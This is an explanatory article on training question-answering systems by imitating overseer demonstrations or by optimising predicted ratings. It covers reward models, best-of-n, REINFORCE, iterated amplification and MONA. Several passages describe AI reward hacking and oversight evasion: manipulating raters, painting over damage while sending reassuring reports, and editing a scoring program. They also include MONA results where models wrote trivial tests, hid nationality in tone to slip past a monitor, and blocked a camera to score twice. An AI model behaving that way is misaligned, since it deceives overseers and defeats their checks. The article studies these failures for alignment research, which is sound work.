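# Training question-answering systems on predicted overseer ratings or on human demonstrations

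## Two ways to teach a machine to answer questions

Engineers now usually build a question-answering system by training a neural network, in effect a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, rather than by writing out rules. They run the network on many questions and change the numbers slightly so that its answers improve by some measure, called the training signal. A computer can supply this signal for a sum or a game of chess, but for most questions people care about, it has to come from a person, who can either write answers for the system to copy or judge the answers it produces.

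The *answer system* is the learned model that takes a question and gives an answer. The *overseer* is the person, sometimes assisted by machines, whose answers or judgments supply the training signal. A *demonstration* is an answer the overseer writes for the system to imitate. A *rating* is the overseer's judgment of an answer, either a score or a choice between two answers. *Imitation training* adjusts the answer system to make the overseer's demonstrations as probable as possible. *Rating-based training* adjusts it to give answers with high ratings, or high predicted ratings.

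The two methods give the learner different information and require different abilities from the overseer. They can look interchangeable because an overseer who writes good answers will presumably also rate good answers highly.

### One question, answered and rated

Take the question "Why does ice float on water?" An overseer giving a demonstration might write: "Water expands by about 9 percent as it freezes, because its molecules lock into an open lattice. Ice is therefore less dense than liquid water, and it floats." An overseer giving ratings writes no answer at all. The system produces some answers, and the overseer scores each one from 0 to 1:

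| Answer from the system | Rating |
|---|---|
| Ice is less dense than water. | 0.6 |
| Ice is full of trapped air bubbles, which hold it up. | 0.4 |
| Ice is cold, and cold things rise. | 0.1 |

The demonstration contains a complete answer, including the lattice, so a system that had never produced an answer with a lattice can learn to do so from it. But it doesn't show how much each part matters, such as whether the 9 percent figure is essential or whether six plain words about density would have been nearly as good. This one example also gives the system no basis for ranking the density answer above the "cold things rise" answer, because the overseer wrote neither.

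Ratings show how much better one answer is than another, including answers the overseer would never have written, such as the system's own typical mistakes. But a score of 0.1 doesn't reveal the right explanation, and if the system never mentions the lattice, training has no high-scoring answer to reinforce. The overseer can also misjudge an answer. The claim that ice floats because of bubbles is wrong (clear ice floats too), yet an overseer who half remembers school physics may find it plausible, and the system is trained on that opinion.

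The machine's behavior also depends on how the overseer uses the rating scale. *Approval directed agents* (2014), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, considers a machine that takes whichever action it predicts its overseer would rate highest. The machine must decide whether to drive across a bridge. It estimates a 1 percent chance of collapse and expects the overseer to know for certain whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer always gives 1 to the best option and 0 to everything else, the predicted rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for stopping, so the machine crosses. If the overseer instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for stopping and 0 for crossing when the bridge collapses, the predicted rating for crossing is still 0.99, but stopping gets 0.995, so the machine stops. The 0.995 is only an illustration; Christiano advised rating excess caution slightly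 lower than the best option and a wrong crossing much lower. A demonstration doesn't show how much worse one mistake is than the other, because an overseer who knows that the bridge is sound simply drives over it.

### Probabilities, loss and reward

An answer system assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question and usually responds by drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Language models do this one word or word fragment at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces.

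Imitation training raises the probability that the system assigns to the overseer's answer. The usual *loss*, a number that training pushes down, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the system gives the lattice answer a probability of 1 in 100, the loss is about 4.6. At 1 in 2 it is about 0.7, and at certainty it is 0. Engineers call this procedure supervised fine-tuning when they apply it to a language model that has already learned from a large body of text.

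Rating-based training tries to increase a number called the *reward*, which here is the answer's rating. Suppose the system gives the density answer (rated 0.6) with probability 0.5, the bubbles answer (rated 0.4) with probability 0.2, and the cold answer (rated 0.1) with probability 0.3. Its average rating is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.41. Always giving the density answer would raise the average to 0.6. Reinforcement learning methods make such shifts by trial and error: the system samples an answer, the answer receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more probable.

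*Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how language models learn to reason, compares the two objectives. Imitation trains on a stored list of questions and answers, while reinforcement learning needs only the questions because the system generates the answers during training.

For problems with a checkable solution, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct instead of on a human rating. In *Select and Improve*, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. When the reward has to reflect an overseer's judgment, asking the overseer to rate every sampled answer would take far too long. Engineers therefore train a second model, the *rating model* (often called a reward model), to predict the overseer's rating and use the prediction as the reward.

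*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that language models now usually go through both kinds of training, supervised fine-tuning first and then reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for instance, lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training.

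### Judging an answer and writing one

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Someone who has forgotten why ice floats may still recognise the correct explanation, that water molecules freeze into an open lattice that makes ice less dense than water, and reject "cold things rise".

The gap is wider for physical skills. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. They saw no clear way to write a reward formula for a backflip by hand, but the people giving feedback only had to recognize a better attempt. To demonstrate the flip, those people would have had to work the robot's joints by remote control. Christiano remarks in his essay *Against mimicry* that robots already routinely do things that a person at the controls would find very difficult.

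With demonstrations, the overseer's own performance sets the standard, at least when the overseer works alone. With ratings, Christiano's *Approval directed agents* puts the limit at the lesser of the machine's and the overseer's abilities, because the machine takes an action only if it looks good to both. Ratings are still practical because the machine acts on predicted ratings, so the overseer doesn't have to rate every action and can supervise many machines at once. The machine can also predict what the overseer *would* conclude after hours of thought, with assistants and powerful computers, about a choice the machine makes in a fraction of a second.

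Judging an answer is sometimes harder than producing one. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the example of a system that writes novels. Even if the system is much less intelligent than its overseer, it may be able to plagiarise a book without being caught, especially if it rewords the text enough that a search doesn't find the source. The overseer would have to compare the novel with every existing book to rule out plagiarism, while the system needs only one book to copy.

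### Tasks too large for one person

Either method needs a person who can demonstrate the task or judge the results, and for some tasks no such person exists. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the training signal could come from. A computer can score a game, and a person can label images or judge whether a car is driving well. But nobody can demonstrate the design of a whole transit system, or understand enough of one to judge it properly, and the same is true of economic policy or the security of a large computer network. The paper calls these tasks "beyond human scale". One could rate an economic policy by waiting several years for the growth figures, but that is too slow for a learner that needs many rounds of feedback.

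One shortcut is to reward something measurable that usually goes along with what one wants. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society, and warn that a system trained hard enough on it may manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Their own proposal, *amplification*, was to let the overseer consult copies of the answer system. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the work, explains the idea with the network example. A person who cannot plan the whole defence can still divide the task into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how these might interact. These tasks can be divided further, into jobs as small as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Copies of the answer system handle the pieces, and the person combines the results.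 The person and the copies together are the *amplified overseer*, written Amp(M), where M is the answer system.

If the division of labour works, Amp(M) gives better answers than M does alone. It is also slow and resource-intensive, because answering each question requires answering several others. To address this, engineers use *distillation*, training a single fast system on the amplified overseer's answers or ratings. The improved system then serves as the assistant in the next round, and repeating this cycle is called *iterated amplification*.

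Distillation needs a training signal, which can again come from either demonstrations or ratings. In *imitative amplification*, the amplified overseer answers questions and the system learns to copy the answers. In *approval-based amplification*, the amplified overseer rates the system's answers and the system learns to maximise the rating. In both cases, part of the signal now comes from the learner itself, so a flaw in the system can affect the answers or ratings used to train its successor.

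### How the question arose

Training machines to copy people was already common when alignment researchers took up the subject. In *How common is imitation?* (February 2016), Christiano pointed out that object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures, translation systems copy translators, and voice transcription systems copy transcribers. Reinforcement learning and game playing were the main exceptions. He thought the problem with scaling up such imitators was that they might stop working and developers would then replace or supplement them, not that the imitators would become dangerous.

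Christiano had made his case for ratings earlier, in *Approval directed agents* (December 2014), which compared machines that seek approval for each action with machines that pursue a goal. A machine with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and have reason to hide that. Christiano argued that if an apathetic overseer gives superficial ratings, the machine does lacklustre work and someone soon notices, unless the overseer approves of hiding the problem.

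*Against mimicry* discusses a rival idea, the "copycat", a machine that predicts what its user would do and does that. The approach is appealing because the safety argument is very simple: a perfect copycat will not plot to seize power unless its user would. Christiano still judged it seriously flawed, because a real machine often cannot match a person exactly, and the closest match it can manage may be a bad one. The most obvious fallback he saw was to have the machine maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour.

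*Mimicry and meeting halfway* (September 2015) matches the training method to the system's abilities. Ratings seem to suit weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the overseer, while demonstrations seem to suit very powerful ones, which can reproduce human behaviour. The article predicts that practical systems will be strong in some respects and subhuman in others, so one might be able to manipulate a person but not imitate one. It proposes that the human demonstrator do the task in a way the machine can easily copy.

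The following year, Taylor et al. posed a research problem for each approach. For imitation, they asked how to train a system on a large record of questions that one person had answered, with some statistical guarantee that it would eventually give good answers of the kind that person would give. For ratings, they asked how to train systems to take actions that an overseer can accurately assess.

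The 2018 paper on iterated amplification left open how a system should learn from the amplified overseer. It listed this as one of three design decisions, along with which tasks to train on and how to build the overseer. In experiments on toy algorithmic problems, Christiano and colleagues trained the system to predict the overseer's answers. They suspected, however, that in many important applications they would instead learn a reward function from the overseer and train the system to maximise it.

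In February 2019, William Saunders compared the two methods in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum under the name William_S. Saunders had usually thought of iterated amplification as imitation, and claimed that with unlimited computation, a version trained on ratings would perform tasks in much the same way. In practice, imitation could be faster where human data gives a good start, since the system need not find good answers by exploring, and it could bring fewer surprises. Ratings could work better where the human starting point is poor or hard to reproduce exactly. Saunders was most optimistic about systems that combine the two.

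Two other researchers, Wei Dai and Rohin Shah, objected in the comments that Saunders's version of imitation was not imitation as they understood it. Saunders had the system copy the best-rated answer that a search could find. Dai argued that an imitator should give the answer the amplified overseer would give, even if the overseer searches only a little and misses the best one. Christiano added that when he described iterated amplification, he usually named reinforcement learning as the intended method of distillation.

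## How a system learns to predict the overseer's rating

### From a choice to a score

A rating model learns from judgments people have made. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues collected judgments on video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A contractor read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched two clips of one to two seconds each, and picked the better one, called them equally good, or declined to compare them. Each judgment took three to five seconds on average. The researchers stored both clips with a number for each, 1 for the better clip and 0 for the other, or one half each for a tie. They discarded pairs the contractor declined to compare.

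With a question-answering system, the overseer sees a question and two answers instead of two clips. The overseer still gives no score, so training has to work backwards from choices to scores. It relies on an assumption that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model: every answer has a hidden score, and the answer with the higher score usually wins the comparison, more reliably as the gap grows. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, then

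P(overseer prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where e is about 2.718. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives about 73 percent, a difference of 2 about 88 percent and a difference of 4 about 98 percent.

Suppose the rating model gives the density answer to the ice question a score of 1.5 and the bubbles answer a score of 0.5. The predicted chance that the overseer picks the density answer is then 73 percent. The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the overseer picks that answer, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if the overseer picks the bubbles answer. Training lowers the average loss over all the recorded comparisons, which tends to raise the scores of chosen answers and lower those of rejected ones. The scores move more when the overseer makes a choice that had a low predicted probability.

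*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the usual construction. Engineers take a language model and add a small final layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. The model can then score any answer to any question, including answers that nobody has compared. A score is meaningful only relative to other scores, because the formula uses only the differences between them. Adding 100 to every score would leave every predicted choice unchanged.

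People sometimes choose the wrong clip by mistake, and the plain formula makes too little allowance for this. When two clips' scores differ by 10, the formula puts the chance that the overseer will choose the worse one at about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake produces a loss of 10 and distorts the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that contractors answer at random 10 percent of the time, which limits the loss from one mistake to about 3.

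The gap between two scores reflects how consistently people prefer one answer, which need not match how much better it is. An answer with a harmless typo removed might win 99 out of 100 comparisons with the original, which puts it 4.6 points ahead. An answer that corrects a subtle but dangerous error about a drug dose might win only 73 out of 100, because many raters miss the error, and that puts it just 1 point ahead. An overseer who gives scores directly can mark the second difference as larger, as in the bridge example, but only if they notice the error.

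### Scores or choices

Direct scores can be inconsistent between people, since one person's 0.6 may be another person's 0.8. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), a study of judging search results, gives the standard argument for using choices instead: assessors agree more when they say which of two documents is better than when they grade each document separately. The order of the documents can still bias a choice, so the researchers showed each pair to their language-model judge twice, swapping the order the second time, and counted a preference only if both verdicts agreed.

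*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found a weakness in pairwise comparisons. Adding a distracting feature to the material that language-model judges were evaluating flipped their pairwise preferences in 35 percent of cases on average, compared with 9 percent for absolute scores. One plausible reason is that almost any small difference can decide a forced choice between two nearly equal answers, while a small change in a score often leaves the ranking the same. Pairwise choices can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no set of scores can reproduce that.

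Comparisons seem better suited to a crowd of hurried human raters, because each would use a scale differently. The argument for comparisons is weaker when the judge is a language model, which can apply one scale to everything.

### A few real ratings and many predicted ones

The contractors in the robot and Atari experiments judged less than 1 percent of what the systems did. In the simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per task and nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. For the Atari games they used 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed.

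In *Human in counterfactual loop*, published on the online encyclopedia Arbital, Christiano had proposed that people judge a much smaller fraction of a powerful system's decisions. Each time the system needs feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001 percent. A person receives the context and gives a judgment only if the coin comes up heads, possibly long after the decision. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads. A system that makes a million decisions a day would send about ten of them to its overseer, who could spend an hour on each.

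Ten real judgments a day could be enough because a capable predictor has other evidence about people. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them, even without any rated examples of dropped boxes. Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* adds that the learner needs only enough ratings to confirm a few general hypotheses, such as that the overseer approves of actions with results the overseer wants, and can work out what those results are by watching how people behave. A weak predictor can't do this and needs to consult the overseer often. Even with a strong predictor, Christiano would not set the probability of consulting the overseer to zero, since overseers need some practice and the machine needs some contact with them.

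The coin also helps when the questions change over time. Developers often collect training data before releasing a system, and the questions may be different by the time it is released. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano points out that if an unpredictable draw picks the cases for rating *after* the system has decided them, the rated cases are a fair sample of all cases, so a system that does well on them should do well in general.

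This guarantee is weak for rare disasters. If a system makes a terrible mistake once in a million decisions, and the overseer sees one decision in 100,000, a rated example of the mistake will turn up about once in 100 billion decisions. *Active learning for opaque predictors* poses the resulting problem of how to use the predictions to choose which few questions should get human feedback. Christiano and colleagues tried a simple version, in which they trained several rating models on different samples of the data and sent contractors the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this made performance worse.

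### Rating a proposal or rating its result

What the system predicts also depends on when the overseer gives the rating. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* defines the rating of an action as what the overseer would say if the system asked "How do you rate action a?" instead of taking the action. So the overseer judges a proposal without seeing any results.

An overseer who waits for results before rating an action has more information, but the system has also had time to shape what the overseer believes, so training can reward it for misleading the overseer. For example, a household system could deal with a damp wall by finding and repairing the leak, which is slow and messy, or by painting over the stain and sending reassuring reports. A month later, the owner sees a clean wall and might rate the repair 0.8, because of the mess, and the paint 0.95, so a system that maximises the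 later rating would choose the paint. If the owner had instead read both plans at the start, the paint might have received 0.05.

Abram Demski drew this distinction in a 2018 essay, *Stable Pointers to Value II*, and Steven Byrnes restated it in March 2026 in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (IDA is another name for iterated amplification). Both start with a simpler case, in which a machine built to maximise the output of a scoring program has an incentive to edit the program so that it gives high scores. Designers can remove that incentive by having the *current* program evaluate each plan, since it will normally give a low score to a plan to edit it. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, which means seizing control of one's own reward. In the hard problem, the score comes from a person, and the machine gains by deceiving or manipulating that person.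 The remedy is similar. The person as they are now evaluates each plan, and someone who hasn't been brainwashed will usually reject a plan to brainwash them.

Byrnes sees two difficulties. First, a capable machine would consider billions or trillions of plans, so it needs a learned model of the overseer to judge them, and the model's judgments may differ from the overseer's. Second, the model shares the overseer's ignorance, which limits the machine's planning. If the machine is inventing new nanotechnology and considers an idea no human has ever had, an accurate model of today's overseer has no basis for judging it. Demski had framed the second difficulty more broadly, asking how a system that seeks approval for individual actions could compete with one that plans ahead.

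Christiano's remedy for an ignorant overseer was to let the overseer consult the system. Byrnes doubts that iterated amplification would work but thinks the idea of approval is worth saving, and looks for support in human psychology. In Byrnes's example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking Alex is honest, and Hugh would later approve. But while considering the trick, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it, and this counts against the plan. The example makes it more believable that a capable mind can be guided by imagined approval, though Byrnes says it isn't a design for a machine. A commenter on the essay objected that imagined approval can drift away from what is actually good, with nothing to correct it. This is the first difficulty again, and a good reason to keep consulting the real overseer now and then.

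### MONA: approval one step at a time

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned the idea into a training method and tested it. They focused on multi-step tasks, in which an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest sum of its immediate reward and all the rewards expected afterwards. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

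r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Later rewards don't enter the sum, so training never strengthens an early action because it made a later trick possible. The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

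In the first of three test environments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether each one was valid and correct, but not on whether together they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, it received less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had to prompt the model to act as a bad programmer to give it room to improve, and they suspect this affected its learning in subtle ways.

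In the second environment, the model reviewed loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, and then made a decision using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow matched the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality matched it 100 percent of the time. Models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than is possible without access to nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. They had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA-trained models reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect their decisions.

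The third, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent earns a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a block going in, so an agent that first obstructs the camera's view can score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reported the final rates from data released by Farquhar's team, then replaced the exact approval signal with a learned one. One small model predicted how likely an action was to belong to intended behavior, another predicted how likely it was to belong to cheating, and the difference between their predictions served as the approval signal.

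| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row provides little evidence about safety. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Heath acknowledges that an agent that mostly fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. Still, the row gives a first look at Byrnes's learned stand-in, which failed to teach the agent the task in these runs.

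MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task by replacing the overseer's estimate with an actual outcome. A frozen copy of a model read the summary and made the decision, and the summary received approval if the decision was good. The trained model again learned to put nationality into the tone of its summaries, this time for the frozen copy. The researchers rank six ways of constructing approval by safety. In the safest, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In the least safe, the overseer plays out the whole task and rates the result, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

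MONA can also keep a system from learning good actions that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that top players at first thought was a blunder. An overseer would have rated the move poorly, and a MONA-trained player would probably never have learned it. The method also doesn't stop cheating that fits into a single step, such as code that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers, or a reply that flatters the user. The steps therefore have to be small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar's team advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still notice and correct those systems' cheating. The method changes little for a system that gives one answer to one question, because rating the answer as it stands already leaves out later consequences.

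### How accurately current models predict ratings

All of these schemes need a good predictor of human judgment. Since about 2024, developers have increasingly supplemented rating models that output a single number with language models that write a critique of an answer before giving a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes two ways to train these critique-writing models. One checks only whether the final preference matches the human's, so a poor critique can still pass if it ends in the right choice. The other also checks the critique. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained both kinds of rating model and found that the critique-writing kind had to start from a model that already reasoned before responding, since an ordinary chat model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) didn't work.

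Developers can also give the judge a written rubric. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, wrote one for philosophical and strategic arguments, which have no answer key. Their dataset contains 951 critiques of arguments, which experts rated from 0 to 1 for overall quality and for six narrower qualities such as clarity and correctness. A short critique took 5 to 15 minutes to rate. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used a condensed version of the rubric, telling a model to think step by step and then return all seven scores. The reasoning used so many tokens (word fragments) that most responses from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, hit a 1,024-token limit before reaching the scores.

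To measure accuracy, Cooper and colleagues took pairs of critiques of the same argument and checked whether a model ranked them in the same order as the main human rater. The penalty for a wrong order was the difference between the two human scores, so reversing critiques scored 0.9 and 0.1 counted far more than reversing critiques scored 0.5 and 0.4. Random guessing gave an average error of 0.173. The best model they tested, GPT-5 from August 2025, had an average error of 0.080, just under half as much. Extended "thinking" mode sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Some individual errors were very large. Claude Opus 4 gave 0.9 to a critique that three experts had rated 0, 0 and 0.05, after writing a long and orderly analysis of why it was excellent.

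In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 follow-up, researchers used these expert ratings to train Qwen 3.6-27B, a model with downloadable weights, as a judge. The model output a single digit from 0 to 9 with no written reasoning. Its rating was the average of the ten possible digits, weighted by the probability it gave to each. The researchers trained it to produce a bell-shaped spread of probability around the expert's score. Matching only the average would have let the model predict a middling 0.5 by giving equal probability to "worthless" and "perfect".

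Before training, reasoning reduced Qwen's error only slightly, from 0.108 to 0.100. The benefit was larger for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a newer and stronger model, whose error fell from 0.065 to 0.050. The researchers then trained Qwen on five different splits of the data, testing it each time on critiques it hadn't seen. Qwen improved on every split, and on average training closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8.

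Most of the gain came from bad critiques. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 machine-written critiques 0.1 or lower. Untrained Qwen gave 29 percent of them a score of 0.9 or more, compared with 10 percent of equally bad critiques by humans. After training, it scored none in either group that high. Fluent, confident prose may have misled the untrained model. The dataset may also have exaggerated the effect, because Cooper's team deliberately included some machine-written critiques that earlier judges had overrated. The trained judge kept its advantage when the researchers had the critiques rewritten, so it wasn't merely recognising particular wording.

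Three passes through the training data were too few. On one division of the data, the error fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after three passes and 0.053 after twelve, even though the longer run used fewer critiques (262 instead of 343). These figures mostly measure agreement with one person's judgment, because Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the dataset's 1,458 ratings. Matching that judgment is the right target for a rating model, but the figures don't show whether the judgment is correct. The researchers hadn't yet used the judge to train another system, and they expected such a system to find answers that exploit the judge's mistakes.

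## How ratings change the system's answers

A rating model that overrates some bad answers can do a little harm or a great deal, depending on how training uses its predictions. Suppose an answer system has only three possible answers to some question:

| Answer | Probability | Predicted rating | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct but plain | 0.70 | 6 | 6 |
| B, correct and thorough | 0.25 | 8 | 8 |
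| C, fluent but wrong | 0.05 | 9 | 2 |

Both scores run from 0 to 10, and true quality is the rating a perfectly informed overseer would give. The rating model's predictions are accurate for A and B but far off for C. The probabilities are those of the *reference system*, the system before any training on ratings. The example also assumes that the overseer writes A, B and C in these same proportions, so the reference system already imitates the overseer perfectly.

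### Copying the overseer

For each answer X* that the overseer has written, imitation training moves the system's parameters in the direction

∇ log p(X*),

where p(X*) is the probability the system gives to that answer, log is the natural logarithm, and ∇ (the gradient) is the direction of change that increases the quantity after it fastest. Training ends when the system gives each answer as often as the overseer does. Here that means 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, for an average quality of 0.70 × 6 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.05 × 2 = 6.3. Imitation doesn't use the rating model, so the mistake about C does no harm, and the correct judgment that B beats A does no good.

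### Picking the best of several answers

The simplest way to use ratings, *best-of-n*, leaves the system unchanged. It draws n answers from the system and outputs the one with the highest predicted rating. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-n outputs a particular answer, provided no two answers have the same rating:

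Fⁿ − Gⁿ,

where F is the chance that a single draw has a rating no higher than that answer's, and G is the chance that it has a lower one. With n = 4, A comes out only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. The chance of drawing no C is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, so B comes out with probability 0.57 and C with the remaining 0.19. Average quality is 6.4, slightly better than imitation.

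Average quality peaks at just under 6.5 with n = 3 and falls to 2.2 with n = 64, while the average predicted rating keeps climbing towards 9. C is rare, so the system is unlikely to draw it when it draws only a few answers, but with n = 64, at least one of the draws is C about 96 percent of the time.

In *search then copy*, the system draws n answers to a question, the rating model picks the best one, X*, and training applies the imitation update ∇ log p(X*). This method needs questions and a rating model, but no answers from the overseer. The textbook calls it rejection sampling and reports that successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per question.

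If the copying is perfect, one round of best-of-4 produces a system that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19. The next round picks the best of four answers from that system, which is equivalent to picking the best of 16 from the original. A third round is equivalent to picking the best of 64, which makes C the answer 96 percent of the time.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a noisier version of this loop. Image generators often offer users four pictures, and the chosen ones can end up in the training data of later generators. The researchers assumed that users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, extended to more than two options. They proved that repeated choosing and copying converges on the highest-scoring outputs the first generator could produce, provided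 it gives those outputs some probability. This happens even though the later generators are trained without scores or rejected pictures. With K options, one round can multiply an output's probability by at most K, so with four options C could rise from 0.05 to no more than 0.20. Mixing original data into every round still raises the average reward, but limits how far the generator drifts.

### Weighting answers by their ratings

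REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, also learns from the system's own answers, but it uses the bad ones too. The system draws an answer X, the rating model gives it a rating r(X), and training moves the parameters in the direction

(r(X) − b) × ∇ log p(X).

The number b is the *baseline*, usually an average of other ratings. Training makes answers rated above the baseline more probable and those rated below it less probable. The gradient is the same as in imitation training, so REINFORCE in effect trains the system to imitate its own answers, each with a weight that can be negative.

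To see what the baseline does, suppose each answer has one adjustable score, its probability is proportional to e raised to that score, and the step size is 1. Without a baseline, drawing A raises A's score by (1 − 0.7) × 6 = 1.8, although A has the worst rating. Drawing B lowers A's score by 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, and drawing C lowers it by 6.3. Averaged over how often the system draws each answer, A's score falls by about 0.46. With a baseline of 6.65, the average predicted rating, the three changes to A's score are −0.2, −0.9 and −1.6, and their average, weighted the same way, is again about −0.46.

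A baseline shifts every rating by the same amount, which doesn't change the average update. Adding a constant to every rating pushes up the probabilities of all the answers, but those probabilities must add up to 1, so the pushes cancel on average. The baseline only makes individual updates less erratic.

One good baseline for an answer is the average rating of the other answers drawn for the same question, as in *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024). If the draws are A, A, B and A, and B is rated 2 points higher than A, then B scores 2 points above its baseline and each A scores 0.67 below its own. Search then copy would instead train only on B.

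B gains most at first, even though C has the highest rating. The average update raises B's score by 0.34 and C's by 0.12, because the system draws B five times as often. If every update equals the average one, B's probability reaches 0.87 after seven updates, and average quality rises to 7.4, far higher than best-of-n achieves at any n. By then the average predicted rating is close to 8, so B barely beats the baseline, while C still beats it by a full point. After 20 updates C is the most common answer, and average quality is still falling towards 2. The average predicted rating rises throughout, so nobody could tell from it that training should have stopped after the seventh update.

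*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that REINFORCE in this simple form, even without a baseline, ends up choosing the best-rated option with probability 1 for any constant step size. Earlier proofs needed small or shrinking steps. The system never settles on an answer so fast that it stops drawing anything else, because the update for a drawn answer X contains the factor 1 − p(X), which shrinks as the answer's probability approaches 1. This addresses the main worry with large steps, that the system might settle on a mediocre answer before trying the others properly.

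The proof assumes a finite set of options, no ties in their average ratings, and a separate parameter for each option. Neural networks share parameters between answers, so changing a parameter to favour one answer also changes the probabilities of others. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to a simple kind of parameter sharing, under further conditions. That setting is still much simpler than a large language model, so training is proven to end at "always C" in the example, but a similar outcome is only plausible in real systems.

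### Why one rating still needs reinforcement learning

In the comments under Saunders's post, Rohin Shah asked why training on ratings would need reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually has to work out which of many earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward, but here the system seemed to take only one action, giving an answer, which the overseer then rated.

Christiano replied that the algorithm would still need REINFORCE and a "value function baseline", since the system has to output words one at a time. He added that one could call the problem "contextual bandits" instead, a standard name for making one choice at a time in varying circumstances. Shah suggested how to write it as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The state is the question plus the unfinished answer, and each action adds a word. The reward is zero for every action except the one that ends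 the answer, where it is the overseer's rating.

In imitation training, the demonstration supplies the right next word at every position, so the system can learn each word directly. A rating doesn't specify the right words, and engineers can't find them by rating and comparing every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word answers. Engineers also can't calculate how a small change in the parameters would change the rating of a sampled answer, because sampled words change abruptly and a human overseer's rating isn't a formula they can differentiate. REINFORCE needs only the rating and the gradient of the system's log-probabilities, which is why Shah described it as the standard method for rewards one can't differentiate.

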